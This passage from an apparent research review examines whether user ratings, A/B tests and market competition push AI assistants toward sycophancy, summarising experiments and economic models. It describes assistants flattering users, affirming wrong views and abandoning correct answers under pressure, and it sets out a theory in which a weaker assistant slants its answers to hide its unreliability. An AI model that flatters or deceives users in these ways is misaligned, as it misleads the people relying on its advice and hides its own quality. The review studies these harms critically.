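Agreement is often correct, and voters who prefer it may be right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues split the votes by the kind of claim. They also compared Arena with two datasets that developers and researchers had collected from recruited raters. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

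| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The paper concludes that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fits the two sets of recruited raters fairly well. It fits Arena less well, because the preference there was strongest when users were wrong about a moral question or about other people. The 23.4-point figure may rest on little more than a hundred comparisons. If so, chance could shift it by several points, but it would still be large. In Arena, the preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes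 conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrank.

One plausible reason for the difference is that Arena's voters bring their own questions. Someone who has just described a quarrel with a friend has a personal stake in the answer, unlike a crowdworker pretending to have written the same message. If so, developers who rely on hired raters would get feedback that favors flattery less than developers who rely on their users, as OpenAI did when it added thumbs ratings to its training.

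A larger study of voters found a similar pattern, but with more weight on substance. Prolific, a company that sells access to study participants, had 23,707 people in Britain and the United States talk to pairs of anonymous models about whatever mattered to them. Prolific reports that participants rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that training a model on the pooled votes would still make it sycophantic. These findings are compatible because, if flattery wins any votes, a developer gains by adding it to an answer whose substance already matches the competition's, and the leading models are often close in substance.

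Training can also produce sycophancy without any users voting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for 20 admirable values, including supportiveness and empathy. They never mentioned agreement, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". Small models trained on such instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on instructions that favored the opposite of each value. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the typical effect is probably smaller. But if a company's assistant becomes slightly more sycophantic, the cause may be the company's own grading instructions rather than its customers.

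### Staying and leaving

Votes for individual answers don't measure whether people keep using a product, and companies rarely publish retention data from experiments. An early exception came from Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with companion characters. Its paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a reward model trained on users' behavior, such as whether they kept a conversation going. The chatbot drafted several replies at each turn, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The retention increase is relative, so a rate of 20% would rise to more than 26%.

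The underlying model, GPT-J, was weak even then, and people open a companion app for different reasons than they open ChatGPT. Still, the experiment shows that a company can bring users back more often just by choosing among replies, without anyone rating them. It doesn't show that flattery brought them back, because replies that are funnier or more romantic, or that end with a question, would also keep people talking.

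There is less evidence on people who leave. Most of the technology-minded respondents in *Beyond Benchmarks* used several assistants, which should at least make flattery easier to notice. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analyzed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Some users had given the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and received criticism where ChatGPT had offered praise. One startup founder had tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad business ideas and found that it supported them all.

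Some of these users noticed the flattery but stayed, and told ChatGPT to take on a more critical persona. Others, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, wanted the affirmation. The researchers found posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they heard from people who had thought about it, and they did not track whether anyone switched. Neither this study nor *Beyond Benchmarks* connects flattering answers to later decisions to stay or leave. A company would be best placed to do so if it had given different users more and less agreeable versions, as OpenAI did with HH, and counted who came back.

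Ordinary usage records would be a poor substitute, because many assistants now remember their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, then a message in which that user made a doubtful claim. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A long-standing customer may therefore get more agreement than a new one, and would also lose more by leaving, because a rival assistant would have no memory of them. Loyal users could therefore have the most agreeable assistants even if none of them stayed because of the agreement.

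## Experiments in which people choose or rate agreeable and critical assistants

Experiments can isolate the effect of agreement from other reasons people stay with an assistant better than records of ordinary use can, because experimenters can instruct the same model to respond to users' opinions in different ways. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of choice. In it, 500 American adults described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then discussed it for three turns with each of three assistants labeled only A, B and C. One was sycophantic, which in this study meant agreeing with and supporting the user's views. Another was neutral and presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the third questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. When asked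 which assistant they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% of participants picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random.

People who picked the agreeable assistant were more likely than the others to say that their favorite had understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging assistant to call their favorite the easiest to talk to. But they were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity.

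People don't seem to go to an AI assistant looking for emotional support or validation. In another of the team's studies, 228 people rated how much different kinds of support would matter to them, and they valued these two far more from someone close to them than from an AI. Yet when 391 other people talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant, the sycophantic one scored higher on both, by about half a standard deviation for emotional support and almost three quarters for validation. The two assistants did not differ detectably on practical advice. A company that asked people what they wanted would therefore get a different answer from one that recorded which conversations they liked, as A/B tests do.

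All three assistants in the choice experiment ran on the same version of GPT-4o. Because language models tend to affirm people even without instructions to do so, Ibrahim and colleagues produced the neutral replies in two steps. The model first answered with no instruction about taking sides, and a second pass then removed any validating language. The neutral assistant was therefore less affirming than GPT-4o normally is, and participants had no option to choose GPT-4o's normal replies. The result is good evidence that most people prefer an affirming assistant to one that withholds affirmation, but the experiment could not show whether they would prefer more affirmation than existing products give them.

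The researchers also counted all affirmation as sycophantic, whether or not the user deserved it. Participants brought their own problems, and some were presumably in the right, so some of the votes may have gone to an assistant that was right to affirm them. But 54.6% is probably a low estimate of how the sycophantic assistant would do against the neutral one alone, since some people who picked the challenging assistant would presumably have picked the sycophantic one second.

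### Three weeks with the same assistant

People might enjoy a flattering assistant at first and then tire of it, as OpenAI implied when it blamed the HH update on too much attention to short-term feedback. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant were to have 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. The researchers picked topics where the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do some harm.

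The sycophantic assistant remained appealing over the three weeks. People who used it felt more understood from the start than those with the neutral one, and the gap widened over time, even though the assistants remembered nothing between conversations. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterward and more firmly intended to follow the advice. Their mood after the conversations stayed flat or fell slightly over time, so there is no sign that the emotional boost grew, but they did not get bored of the assistant either.

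The sycophantic assistant left participants less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, which they rated 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral assistant, though they spent no less time with other people. Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by their friends and family than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points. The sycophantic group also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to someone close to them.

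These effects are small, and a three-week study can't show whether they would grow. They still bear on whether users notice the harm from flattery in time to choose differently. Nobody can perceive a drop of a fifth of a point in satisfaction with their own social life and trace it to a chatbot, since the drop only shows up when researchers compare groups. Even if the harm grew, it would not drive users away, because someone who finds friends less satisfying has more reason to talk to the assistant.

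Dropout in the study is also a rough measure of retention. About 16% of the people with an assistant failed to complete all 12 sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly among the three assistants. If people had found the challenging assistant unpleasant enough to avoid, more of its users should have dropped out. But participants, unlike ordinary users, earned a $10 bonus for finishing, which gave them a reason to put up with an annoying assistant.

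### Compared with an assistant that disapproves

Much of the evidence that people prefer sycophancy comes from a harsher comparison. Cheng and colleagues first found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong every time, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

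The team then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they had behaved badly. The sycophantic replies took the same position as GPT-4o, which had sided with the original poster in all four disputes. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns.

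Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the experiments with reported percentages, trust in the assistant's ability was 6 to 8% higher, trust in its integrity 6 to 9% higher, and the stated likelihood of returning 13% higher. These percentages compare average ratings on a scale, so the 13% increase does not mean that 13% more people would return.

The same replies made people worse at handling the dispute. In the live chats, participants who had talked to the sycophantic assistant felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes, where participants were 21% less willing to repair the relationship in one experiment and 28% less willing in the other. When people wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a critical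 reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

None of this shows what people would choose if the alternative were milder. The critical assistant disapproved of the user's actions, and people would unsurprisingly rather hear that they had acted reasonably. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, explaining that participants often took replies meant to be neutral as implicit approval. That also helps explain why Ibrahim's team removed affirming language from its neutral replies.

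One of the experiments with imagined disputes casts some doubt on OpenAI's plan to offer warmth with less agreement. Half of the 804 participants read a warm, humanlike reply and half read a neutral, machinelike one. Participants rated the reply's quality higher and were more willing to return when it took their side, but its style had no significant effect on either measure. Warmth may matter more to people who talk to an assistant every day than to someone reading a single reply, but this experiment provides no evidence that a friendly tone can make up for disagreement.

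Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar preference in three experiments on political discussions, with 3,285 participants in total. Participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones that challenged their beliefs, and chose to interact with them. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. Participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o in one experiment, and abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5 in another. Both experiments included a chatbot with no special instructions. The third experiment left out that version and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The reported preference is for sycophantic over disagreeable chatbots, so it doesn't establish that people want more agreement than the default chatbot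 gives them.

The third experiment also separated validation from one-sided facts, which usually go together. Some chatbots presented facts that supported or opposed the user's view, and others only validated or disagreed with it. People's enjoyment came from validation, while one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. In principle, a developer could therefore give users a fairer account of the facts without losing much of what they like, as long as the assistant still made them feel validated.

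People are poor judges of which chatbot is fair, so fairness would be hard to learn from their ratings. Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called the sycophantic assistant "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who wants an impartial assistant may therefore pick the one that agrees with them.

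### Compared with the default

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain tested how flattering versions of an assistant do against the default, GPT-5.4-mini. A company needs this comparison when deciding whether to make its assistant more flattering. They instructed an objective version to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The soft-sycophantic version had to affirm the user before gently raising any concerns, and the hard-sycophantic version could never say that the user was wrong.

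The researchers first tested how the four versions behaved. One test measured how often each version validated people who asked for advice or expressed a view. In another, each version answered a factual question, and a simulated user then repeatedly challenged the answer in support of a wrong one. The versions had about the same level of knowledge, since all four scored between 53 and 54% on a set of hard questions when no user challenged their answers. Then 200 people each talked with one of the versions about content moderation on social media, the four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics, and afterward rated that version on five-point scales.

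| Version | Validated the user | Correct after pressure | Respect, relative to default | Satisfaction, relative to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 82% | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Default | 78% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94% | 45% | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94% | 9% | +0.03 | −0.12 |

The ratings are adjusted for the topic and participants' initial opinions. The figures for the two sycophantic versions are derived from the study's comparisons of each with the objective version. People liked the objective version much less than the default and trusted it less. The sycophantic versions' ratings showed no statistically significant differences from the default's, even though the hard-sycophantic version gave up almost every correct answer under pressure.

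The study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed differences of up to about a quarter of a point. Satisfaction ratings also had little room to rise, because the default already averaged 4.41 out of 5. A sycophantic version could therefore have a small undetected advantage. But the satisfaction estimates point slightly against an advantage, and a large one looks unlikely.

The objective version's poor ratings are harder to interpret because the researchers also instructed it to be brief, skip unnecessary praise and point out flawed assumptions without being asked. People may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement, and Naveed and Fain say that their design can't distinguish the two. Participants also did not knowingly prefer wrong answers, since they were discussing matters of opinion and the researchers measured accuracy separately, without them.

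In a second study, which used work that can be graded, another 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but their final emails were not detectably better. If a flattering assistant does as well as a candid one on easy tasks, users will have few chances to discover how the flattery harms them. Most of these participants considered their English advanced, so weaker writers might have gained more from criticism.

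Hall and Hart (2026) found much the same for personal problems, according to a Korean article by Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"). In their experiment, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model in its default form. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. The default model had about the same effects as the validating chatbot on liking, enjoyment and the effort people put into thinking.

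Lee gives no effect sizes, so "about the same" could hide a modest difference. Still, both experiments that report comparing a sycophantic version with the default found little or no advantage for the sycophantic one, even though they covered different topics and made the model agree in different ways. This counts against the idea that users are pushing today's assistants toward ever more agreement. It is consistent with approval rising with agreement up to roughly the present level and then leveling off.

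This is less reassuring for a company that wants to reduce sycophancy. A default is just a developer's latest release, and the one in Naveed and Fain's study already validated users in 78% of replies. If a company cut that rate sharply and its rivals did not, its product would be more like Ibrahim's neutral assistant, which lost to the sycophantic one. Users' preferences could then put that company at a disadvantage, even if they gave no company a reason to make its assistant more sycophantic than before.

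How an assistant agrees probably matters too. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes a study by Sun and Wang in which a chatbot changed its opinions to match the participant's. When it also paid compliments, the conversation began to feel less genuine. Without the compliments, people noticed the changes of opinion much less, and many found the chatbot more authentic for coming around to their view. The hard-sycophantic version may have gained nothing in the discussions because its effusive support undid some of the benefit of agreeing. The study also suggests that users might penalize a version like HH, which ChatGPT's users mocked for its praise, but accept one that simply tells them they are right.

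### Short conversations and paid participants

Most participants in these experiments used an assistant only once. They had three turns with each one in Ibrahim's choice experiment, eight in Cheng's live chats, and between three and four per topic in Naveed and Fain's discussions. Their experience was roughly like that of someone trying a new product or voting on Arena, but most of an assistant's users have used it for months. The three-week study comes closer to that, but each participant used only one assistant and so could not compare it with another. No experiment described here let people use both agreeable and critical assistants for weeks and then choose between them.

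The participants were also paid, which could distort the results in either direction. Those in Ibrahim's studies earned a median of $12 an hour, and Naveed and Fain offered $6.67 for about 20 minutes. Someone who discusses a problem because a study requires one may care less about being told they are right than someone who opens ChatGPT after a quarrel. If so, the experiments understate the appeal of agreement. The Arena votes are some evidence for this, since the preference for agreement there was stronger in high-stakes conversations. But the experiments could also overstate that appeal, because people who rely on an assistant's advice have more to lose if it is bad than study participants, who can enjoy a pleasant conversation and forget it.

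The choice of topics probably exaggerates how much agreement affects an assistant's overall popularity. People have a stake in being right about relationship trouble, personal dilemmas and politics, and they can't check the answers quickly, as they can with code. Only the email study was about ordinary work, and its participants were not asked how satisfied they were.

Finally, people can say they would return to an assistant without having to do so. Even in Ibrahim's choice experiment, people named the assistant they would most want to continue with, but did not have to keep using it or pay for it. The agreeable assistant's advantage is harder to find where researchers recorded what people did. The number of messages people exchanged did not differ significantly among Naveed and Fain's four versions, dropout was similar across the three assistants in the three-week study, and Hall and Hart's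 participants wrote more to the chatbot that challenged them. These are poor measures of retention, because the studies set how long people had to take part, and people may write long replies to a critical chatbot to defend themselves.

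## A direct test of whether the market pushes toward more sycophancy

Most of those experiments compared an agreeable assistant with a neutral or critical one, and people could state a preference without having to use the assistant they chose. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a default assistant with a more sycophantic one, and gave a few randomly chosen participants the chatbot they had asked for. They also measured sycophancy in more than a hundred commercial models. They conclude that market forces are not pushing toward greater sycophancy.

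### Thirty decisions, with and without advice

In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each completed ten tasks chosen at random from a set of 30. They decided, for example, how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, or what to pay for two bags of coffee. Seven of the 30 tasks, such as calculating a tax bill, had a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann took the tasks from earlier research by other economists, so they could not pick ones that favored a particular result.

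In each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, such as toward giving the stranger little or a substantial amount. They made their final decision after a chat with the default assistant, a chat with the more sycophantic one, or no chat. Chats lasted two and a half to four minutes and opened with a message that mentioned the user's leaning. Both assistants had instructions to be friendly and brief, but the more sycophantic one had an extra sentence telling it to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". About half the chats in each group used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2.

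To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 possible arguments and had a language model mark which ones the assistant raised in each conversation. They then calculated the share that supported the choice the participant was leaning toward. One participant was leaning toward doing many paid counting jobs. The default assistant gave three arguments for this, including the extra money, and three against, including the boredom, so the share was 50%. Another participant was leaning toward few jobs, and the more sycophantic assistant gave three arguments for that and none against, so the share was 100%. Across all conversations, the share averaged 62% for the default assistant and 77% for the more sycophantic one.

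The default assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise the same argument when that argument favored the side the user leaned toward, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. The advice therefore depended on what the user wanted to hear, so a share above half can't be explained only by people leaning toward the side with more good arguments. The markings also look reliable, since the language model agreed with human raters 79% of the time and the human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time.

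### The default assistant brought people closer together

If sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already favor, it should move people with opposite leanings further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann measured that distance in standard deviations, which reflect how much people's answers to a task normally vary, so answers in dollars and answers in percentages can be compared.

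Without a chat, people with opposite leanings made decisions about 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a default chat, each side moved about 0.11 toward the other, which shrank the gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. The more sycophantic chat shrank it by only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Extra sycophancy therefore prevented most of the narrowing, but it did not make the gap wider than it was without a chat.

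Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap rather than narrow it. The survey had just asked them about sycophancy, which may have made them expect more harm from it. The gap also shrinks less, by 0.13 instead of 0.22, when the researchers measure it as they described it to the experts, scoring the three either-or tasks by how certain people were of their answers.

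The default chat probably brought people's views closer together because it still told them things they had not considered. More than a third of its arguments went against the user's leaning, and it reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations in the tasks with a correct answer. Default chats with more checkable facts also brought people's views closer together. The other 23 tasks have no correct answer, so moving toward the opposite side is not necessarily an improvement. For example, there is no correct amount to give a stranger.

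Sycophancy may do more harm in tasks where agreeing with users misleads them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule. In such tasks, people tend to look only for evidence that fits their first guess. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the experiment as evidence that using AI may strengthen this habit. They also caution that sycophancy could have stronger effects on politics and personal conflict, which their own tasks did not cover.

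### Are companies supplying more of it?

Conlon and Schwardmann sent their standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products as of September 2026. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's default assistant, and all were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic version.

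The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. The estimated trend in the supporting share is a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year (p = 0.766). That implies a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, so a rise of a little over one point a year would also fit the data. Even that would be slow compared with the 15-point gap between the two versions in the experiment.

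Users' preferences could be pushing sycophancy up even though the trend is flat, because companies have been working to reduce it. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after withdrawing HH, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of Claude. The comparison also gives every model equal weight, whether it has a billion users or a few thousand, so it wouldn't show users moving to more agreeable products. And it leaves out the memory features that made many models agree more when they had information about the user.

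### Do users want more of it?

After each chat, participants rated it on five-point scales and chose whether to have the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation. For a randomly selected 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect. Participants rated the more sycophantic chat 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default, and they chose the same chatbot 1.5 percentage points less often.

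These differences are tiny, and the last one is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (its p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10). But the experiment recorded almost 9,000 choices, which gives the 1.5-point difference a margin of error of about 1.6 points and rules out all but a very small preference for more sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* had far fewer participants and could not rule out a modest preference.

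The choice of model mattered more than the extra sycophancy. People chose the same chatbot again 5.6 percentage points more often when it ran on GPT-5.2 than on GPT-4o, without knowing which they had used. This is consistent with the protests over GPT-4o, since a three-minute chat about savings is too short to build the rapport that its admirers missed. But it suggests that in ordinary tasks a company can gain more by improving its model than by making it more agreeable.

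Participants may also have disliked something other than the agreement. The more sycophantic assistant mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. Its replies were usually about two sentences long, so any encouragement took up space that could have gone to information. A commercial assistant can write a longer answer that praises the user's plan and still includes the facts. Users might prefer that to the default, but the experiment did not test it.

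In the tasks without a correct answer, people didn't rate the more sycophantic chat higher than the default chat, even though it left them more certain that they had made the best decision.

### Which tasks and people turn to AI

Even if companies don't make their assistants more sycophantic, sycophancy could do more harm outside the experiment if people mainly ask for advice on decisions where it misleads them. To check this, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants before each decision whether they would rather chat about the current task or a later one. The default chat brought participants' decisions closer together by almost exactly the same amount, 0.20 standard deviations, whether or not they had wanted to chat about that task.

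Participants wanted advice more often on complex tasks and on those with a correct answer, and less often on moral ones. This is mildly reassuring, since they sought advice where it is easiest to check. But none of the study's tasks involved a quarrel with a friend or a question about their own worth, so the finding doesn't show how often people take such matters to an assistant outside the study.

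Heavy users were not easier to mislead either. Among people who used AI at least weekly, the default chat shrank the gap by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among people who used it less. But these averages can't rule out serious harm to a small number of users, such as those who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT.

### A theory of users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple mathematical model to explain how biased advice can bring people together. Two users disagree about the best decision, and both consult an assistant that has some evidence about it. The assistant shifts its advice toward each user's leaning by a certain amount, the slant. The users know that assistants do this, so they subtract the slant they expect and take a weighted average of the result and their own opinion. If *w* is the weight they give the advice, the gap between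 them changes by

*w* × (2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap).

Suppose one investor wants to put $700 into a stock fund and another wants to put in $300, a gap of $400. The assistant's evidence supports $500, and both investors give its advice a weight of one half. The table shows the figures for the investor who wants $700, and the other investor's figures mirror them.

| Slant | Slant the users expect | Assistant recommends | User takes this to mean | Final gap |
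|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $550 | $500 | $200 |
| $100 | $50 | $600 | $550 | $250 |
| $50 | $0 | $550 | $550 | $250 |
| $250 | $0 | $750 | $750 | $450 |

When users expect the full slant, it doesn't affect their decisions, and the gap halves. The gap shrinks less if they underestimate the slant, either because the assistant is more sycophantic than usual or because they are naive. It grows only if the unexpected part of the slant is more than half the original gap, which makes the advice seem more extreme than their own opinion.

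The theory fits the main results, including the weaker effect of the more sycophantic chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think it also explains why less frequent users moved less, since people with little experience of AI may underestimate its slant. But frequent users may have moved more because they give the advice more weight. They rated the chats as considerably more useful, and in the model a larger weight is enough to bring people closer together. This explanation also fits the results of the more sycophantic chats better. Both groups moved by the same negligible amount in those chats, whereas users who underestimated the slant should again have stayed further apart. The comparison is too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

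Other experiments also give some reason to doubt that users correct for flattery. Participants in the studies by Cheng and colleagues often described a sycophantic assistant as objective or fair, which would give them no reason to discount its advice. People may correct better for slant in advice about stocks than in advice about their own behavior.

The theory is of little use for predicting what users will choose, because it assumes they care only about making the right decision and get no pleasure from agreement. It does imply that a gradual increase in sycophancy could be a problem. If each new version were slightly more sycophantic than users expected, it would mislead them a little until they adjusted their expectations.

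### Why other experiments found a preference for sycophancy

The experiments that found a clear preference for sycophancy compared it with assistants that agreed with users less than today's assistants normally do. Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating language from their neutral assistant, and Cheng's team used a comparison assistant that criticized the user. Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, started at about the present level of agreement and increased it. All three results make sense if approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of today's defaults and then levels off or falls. In that case, market pressure could keep sycophancy at its present level without raising it.

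This is an inference from separate experiments. Only *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* covers the whole range with one set of topics, and its ratings follow this pattern.

If the inference is right, users may have helped bring sycophancy to its present level. Companies could have used ratings and A/B tests to find the amount of agreement users like best, which would mean that selection for flattery happened in the past. The earliest models were less sycophantic, which is consistent with this, but the difference could also reflect how developers trained them.

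The most popular level of sycophancy could also be somewhat higher than the present one. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic version went well beyond any product on the market, so it may have overshot that level. If approval falls equally fast on both sides of its peak, the default would beat the more sycophantic version whenever the peak was below about 70%, the midpoint between the two versions' supporting shares. A company could then still win users by raising its supporting share from 62% to 65%.

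Two findings from real use suggest that the market does push toward more sycophancy. OpenAI's test users preferred HH to the version they already had, and Arena's voters tended to pick the more agreeable of two answers, even though both answers usually came from models that had not been instructed to flatter. Neither finding is conclusive, because HH also differed from the earlier version in other ways, and the more agreeable answers on Arena may have been better. But both findings involve modest differences between real products, which are the kind of differences companies choose between.

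The subject of the conversation could also explain part of the disagreement. People may want more validation when discussing personal problems, as Ibrahim's and Cheng's participants did, than when estimating a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann's ratings combine all 30 tasks, so they can't show whether people liked the extra sycophancy better in the moral ones. But Hall and Hart's participants discussed relationship problems and liked a validating chatbot about as much as the default. Their experiment may have missed a small effect, but it suggests that subject alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

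The studies also asked different questions. Ibrahim's participants tried three assistants and then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants used two versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which, and said after each chat whether they wanted the same one again. They found the more agreeable version both less useful and less enjoyable. If people instead found an agreeable assistant less useful but more pleasant, their answer would depend on which question they were asked. Neither study required participants to return the next day.

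Finally, the level of sycophancy people like best may change. Users who get used to constant agreement might come to find today's defaults cold, as some of GPT-4o's admirers found GPT-5. Each increase would then create demand for another, so sycophancy could rise in later years even if it were stable in 2026. People might instead tire of constant agreement, although Ibrahim's participants showed no sign of that in three weeks.

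An experiment could refute the inference by giving people who seek personal advice either a default assistant or an equally informative but slightly more agreeable one, and counting how many return over several months. If more people returned to the agreeable one, the inference would be wrong, because competition would still reward companies for adding sycophancy. It would also be wrong if people stayed just as long with a clearly less agreeable assistant, because user choice would then not be keeping sycophancy from falling.

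## Models and simulations of competition for users

Experiments can show which assistants people prefer now, but not how assistants would change if companies kept adjusting them to win users. Economists study that question with mathematical theories of what a company would do given what users reward. Computer scientists run simulations in which they train a language model on the reactions of imaginary users. The theories reach different conclusions about whether competition encourages sycophancy, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how users judge an answer.

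### Agreement as a sign of quality

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows that a company can gain by telling customers what they already believe, even if they want only the truth. In the paper's theory, newspapers care only about profit and readers get no pleasure from agreement, yet newspapers still slant their reports toward readers' opinions. Readers can't observe a newspaper's quality directly, so they judge it partly by what it reports. If a newspaper announced that scientists had achieved cold fusion, many readers would sensibly conclude that the newspaper was unreliable.

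The same reasoning applies to someone who asks an assistant whether fasting works better than ordinary dieting, and who thinks there is a 70% chance that it does. From this user's point of view, a perfect assistant has a 70% chance of answering yes. An assistant that is right only 70% of the time has a lower chance:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Suppose the user initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be the perfect one or the weaker one. A yes raises the probability that it is perfect to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.58), or about 55%. A no lowers it to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.42), or about 42%. A less accurate assistant would contradict this opinion more often, so the user can draw these conclusions without being vain or careless.

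The weaker assistant can escape the penalty by answering yes in two of every seven cases where its evidence points to no. Its share of yeses then rises from 58% to 70%, and users can no longer tell from its answers that it is the weaker one. If users never learn the truth, no outcome in the theory is more informative than this. Users get worse information, and the company can lose too, because users would pay more for honest reports.

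The outcome changes if users sometimes learn the truth, because a false answer then exposes the weaker assistant. Suppose the weaker assistant is right 80% of the time, starts from the same 70% opinion as the user, and benefits in proportion to the user's belief that it is perfect. When its evidence points to no, answering yes leaves that belief about 9 percentage points higher than answering no would if the user never learns the truth, but about 15 points lower on average if the user does. The assistant therefore does better by answering honestly if users learn the truth at least 38% of the time.

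Some facts about the press fit this account. When weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time, and everyone knows the next day whether it rained. The New York Times's sports editors showed no overall favoritism toward New York's football teams in their predictions from 1994 to 2000, though many readers presumably wanted those teams to win. The theory predicts more slant in coverage of a foreign war or a tax proposal, where the truth emerges slowly if at all.

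Competition helps in this theory because rival newspapers can expose a false report. With enough independent rivals, slant disappears. If a single owner controls all the newspapers and they share one reputation, they never contradict one another, and adding more newspapers changes nothing. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that television news treated Bush and Gore more evenly before the 2000 election in markets with more competition. They contrast their result with a theory by Mullainathan and Shleifer, in which readers enjoy having their opinions confirmed and competition ties reports more closely to what readers already think.

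Users of AI assistants lack two protections that newspaper readers have. Rival newspapers cover the same events, but a rival assistant won't correct bad advice about a family quarrel unless the user asks it the same question. A newspaper also prints the same report for all its readers. In the theory, a newspaper with equal numbers of readers on each side of an issue reports honestly, because a slant that impresses half of them puts off the other half. An assistant writes a separate answer for each user, so it can agree with both sides.

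### Checking only the surprising answers

Agreement looks like a sign of quality when the answer is yes or no, but Cheng and Reshidi show that the opposite can hold when the answer is an estimate. In their theory, a company advertises its assistant's reliability on one topic, such as graduate-level math, and a user asks about another, such as the value of a house, without knowing that the assistant is less reliable there. The company gains nothing from agreement itself, but it wants to hide the lower reliability because users leave once they are convinced that the assistant falls short.

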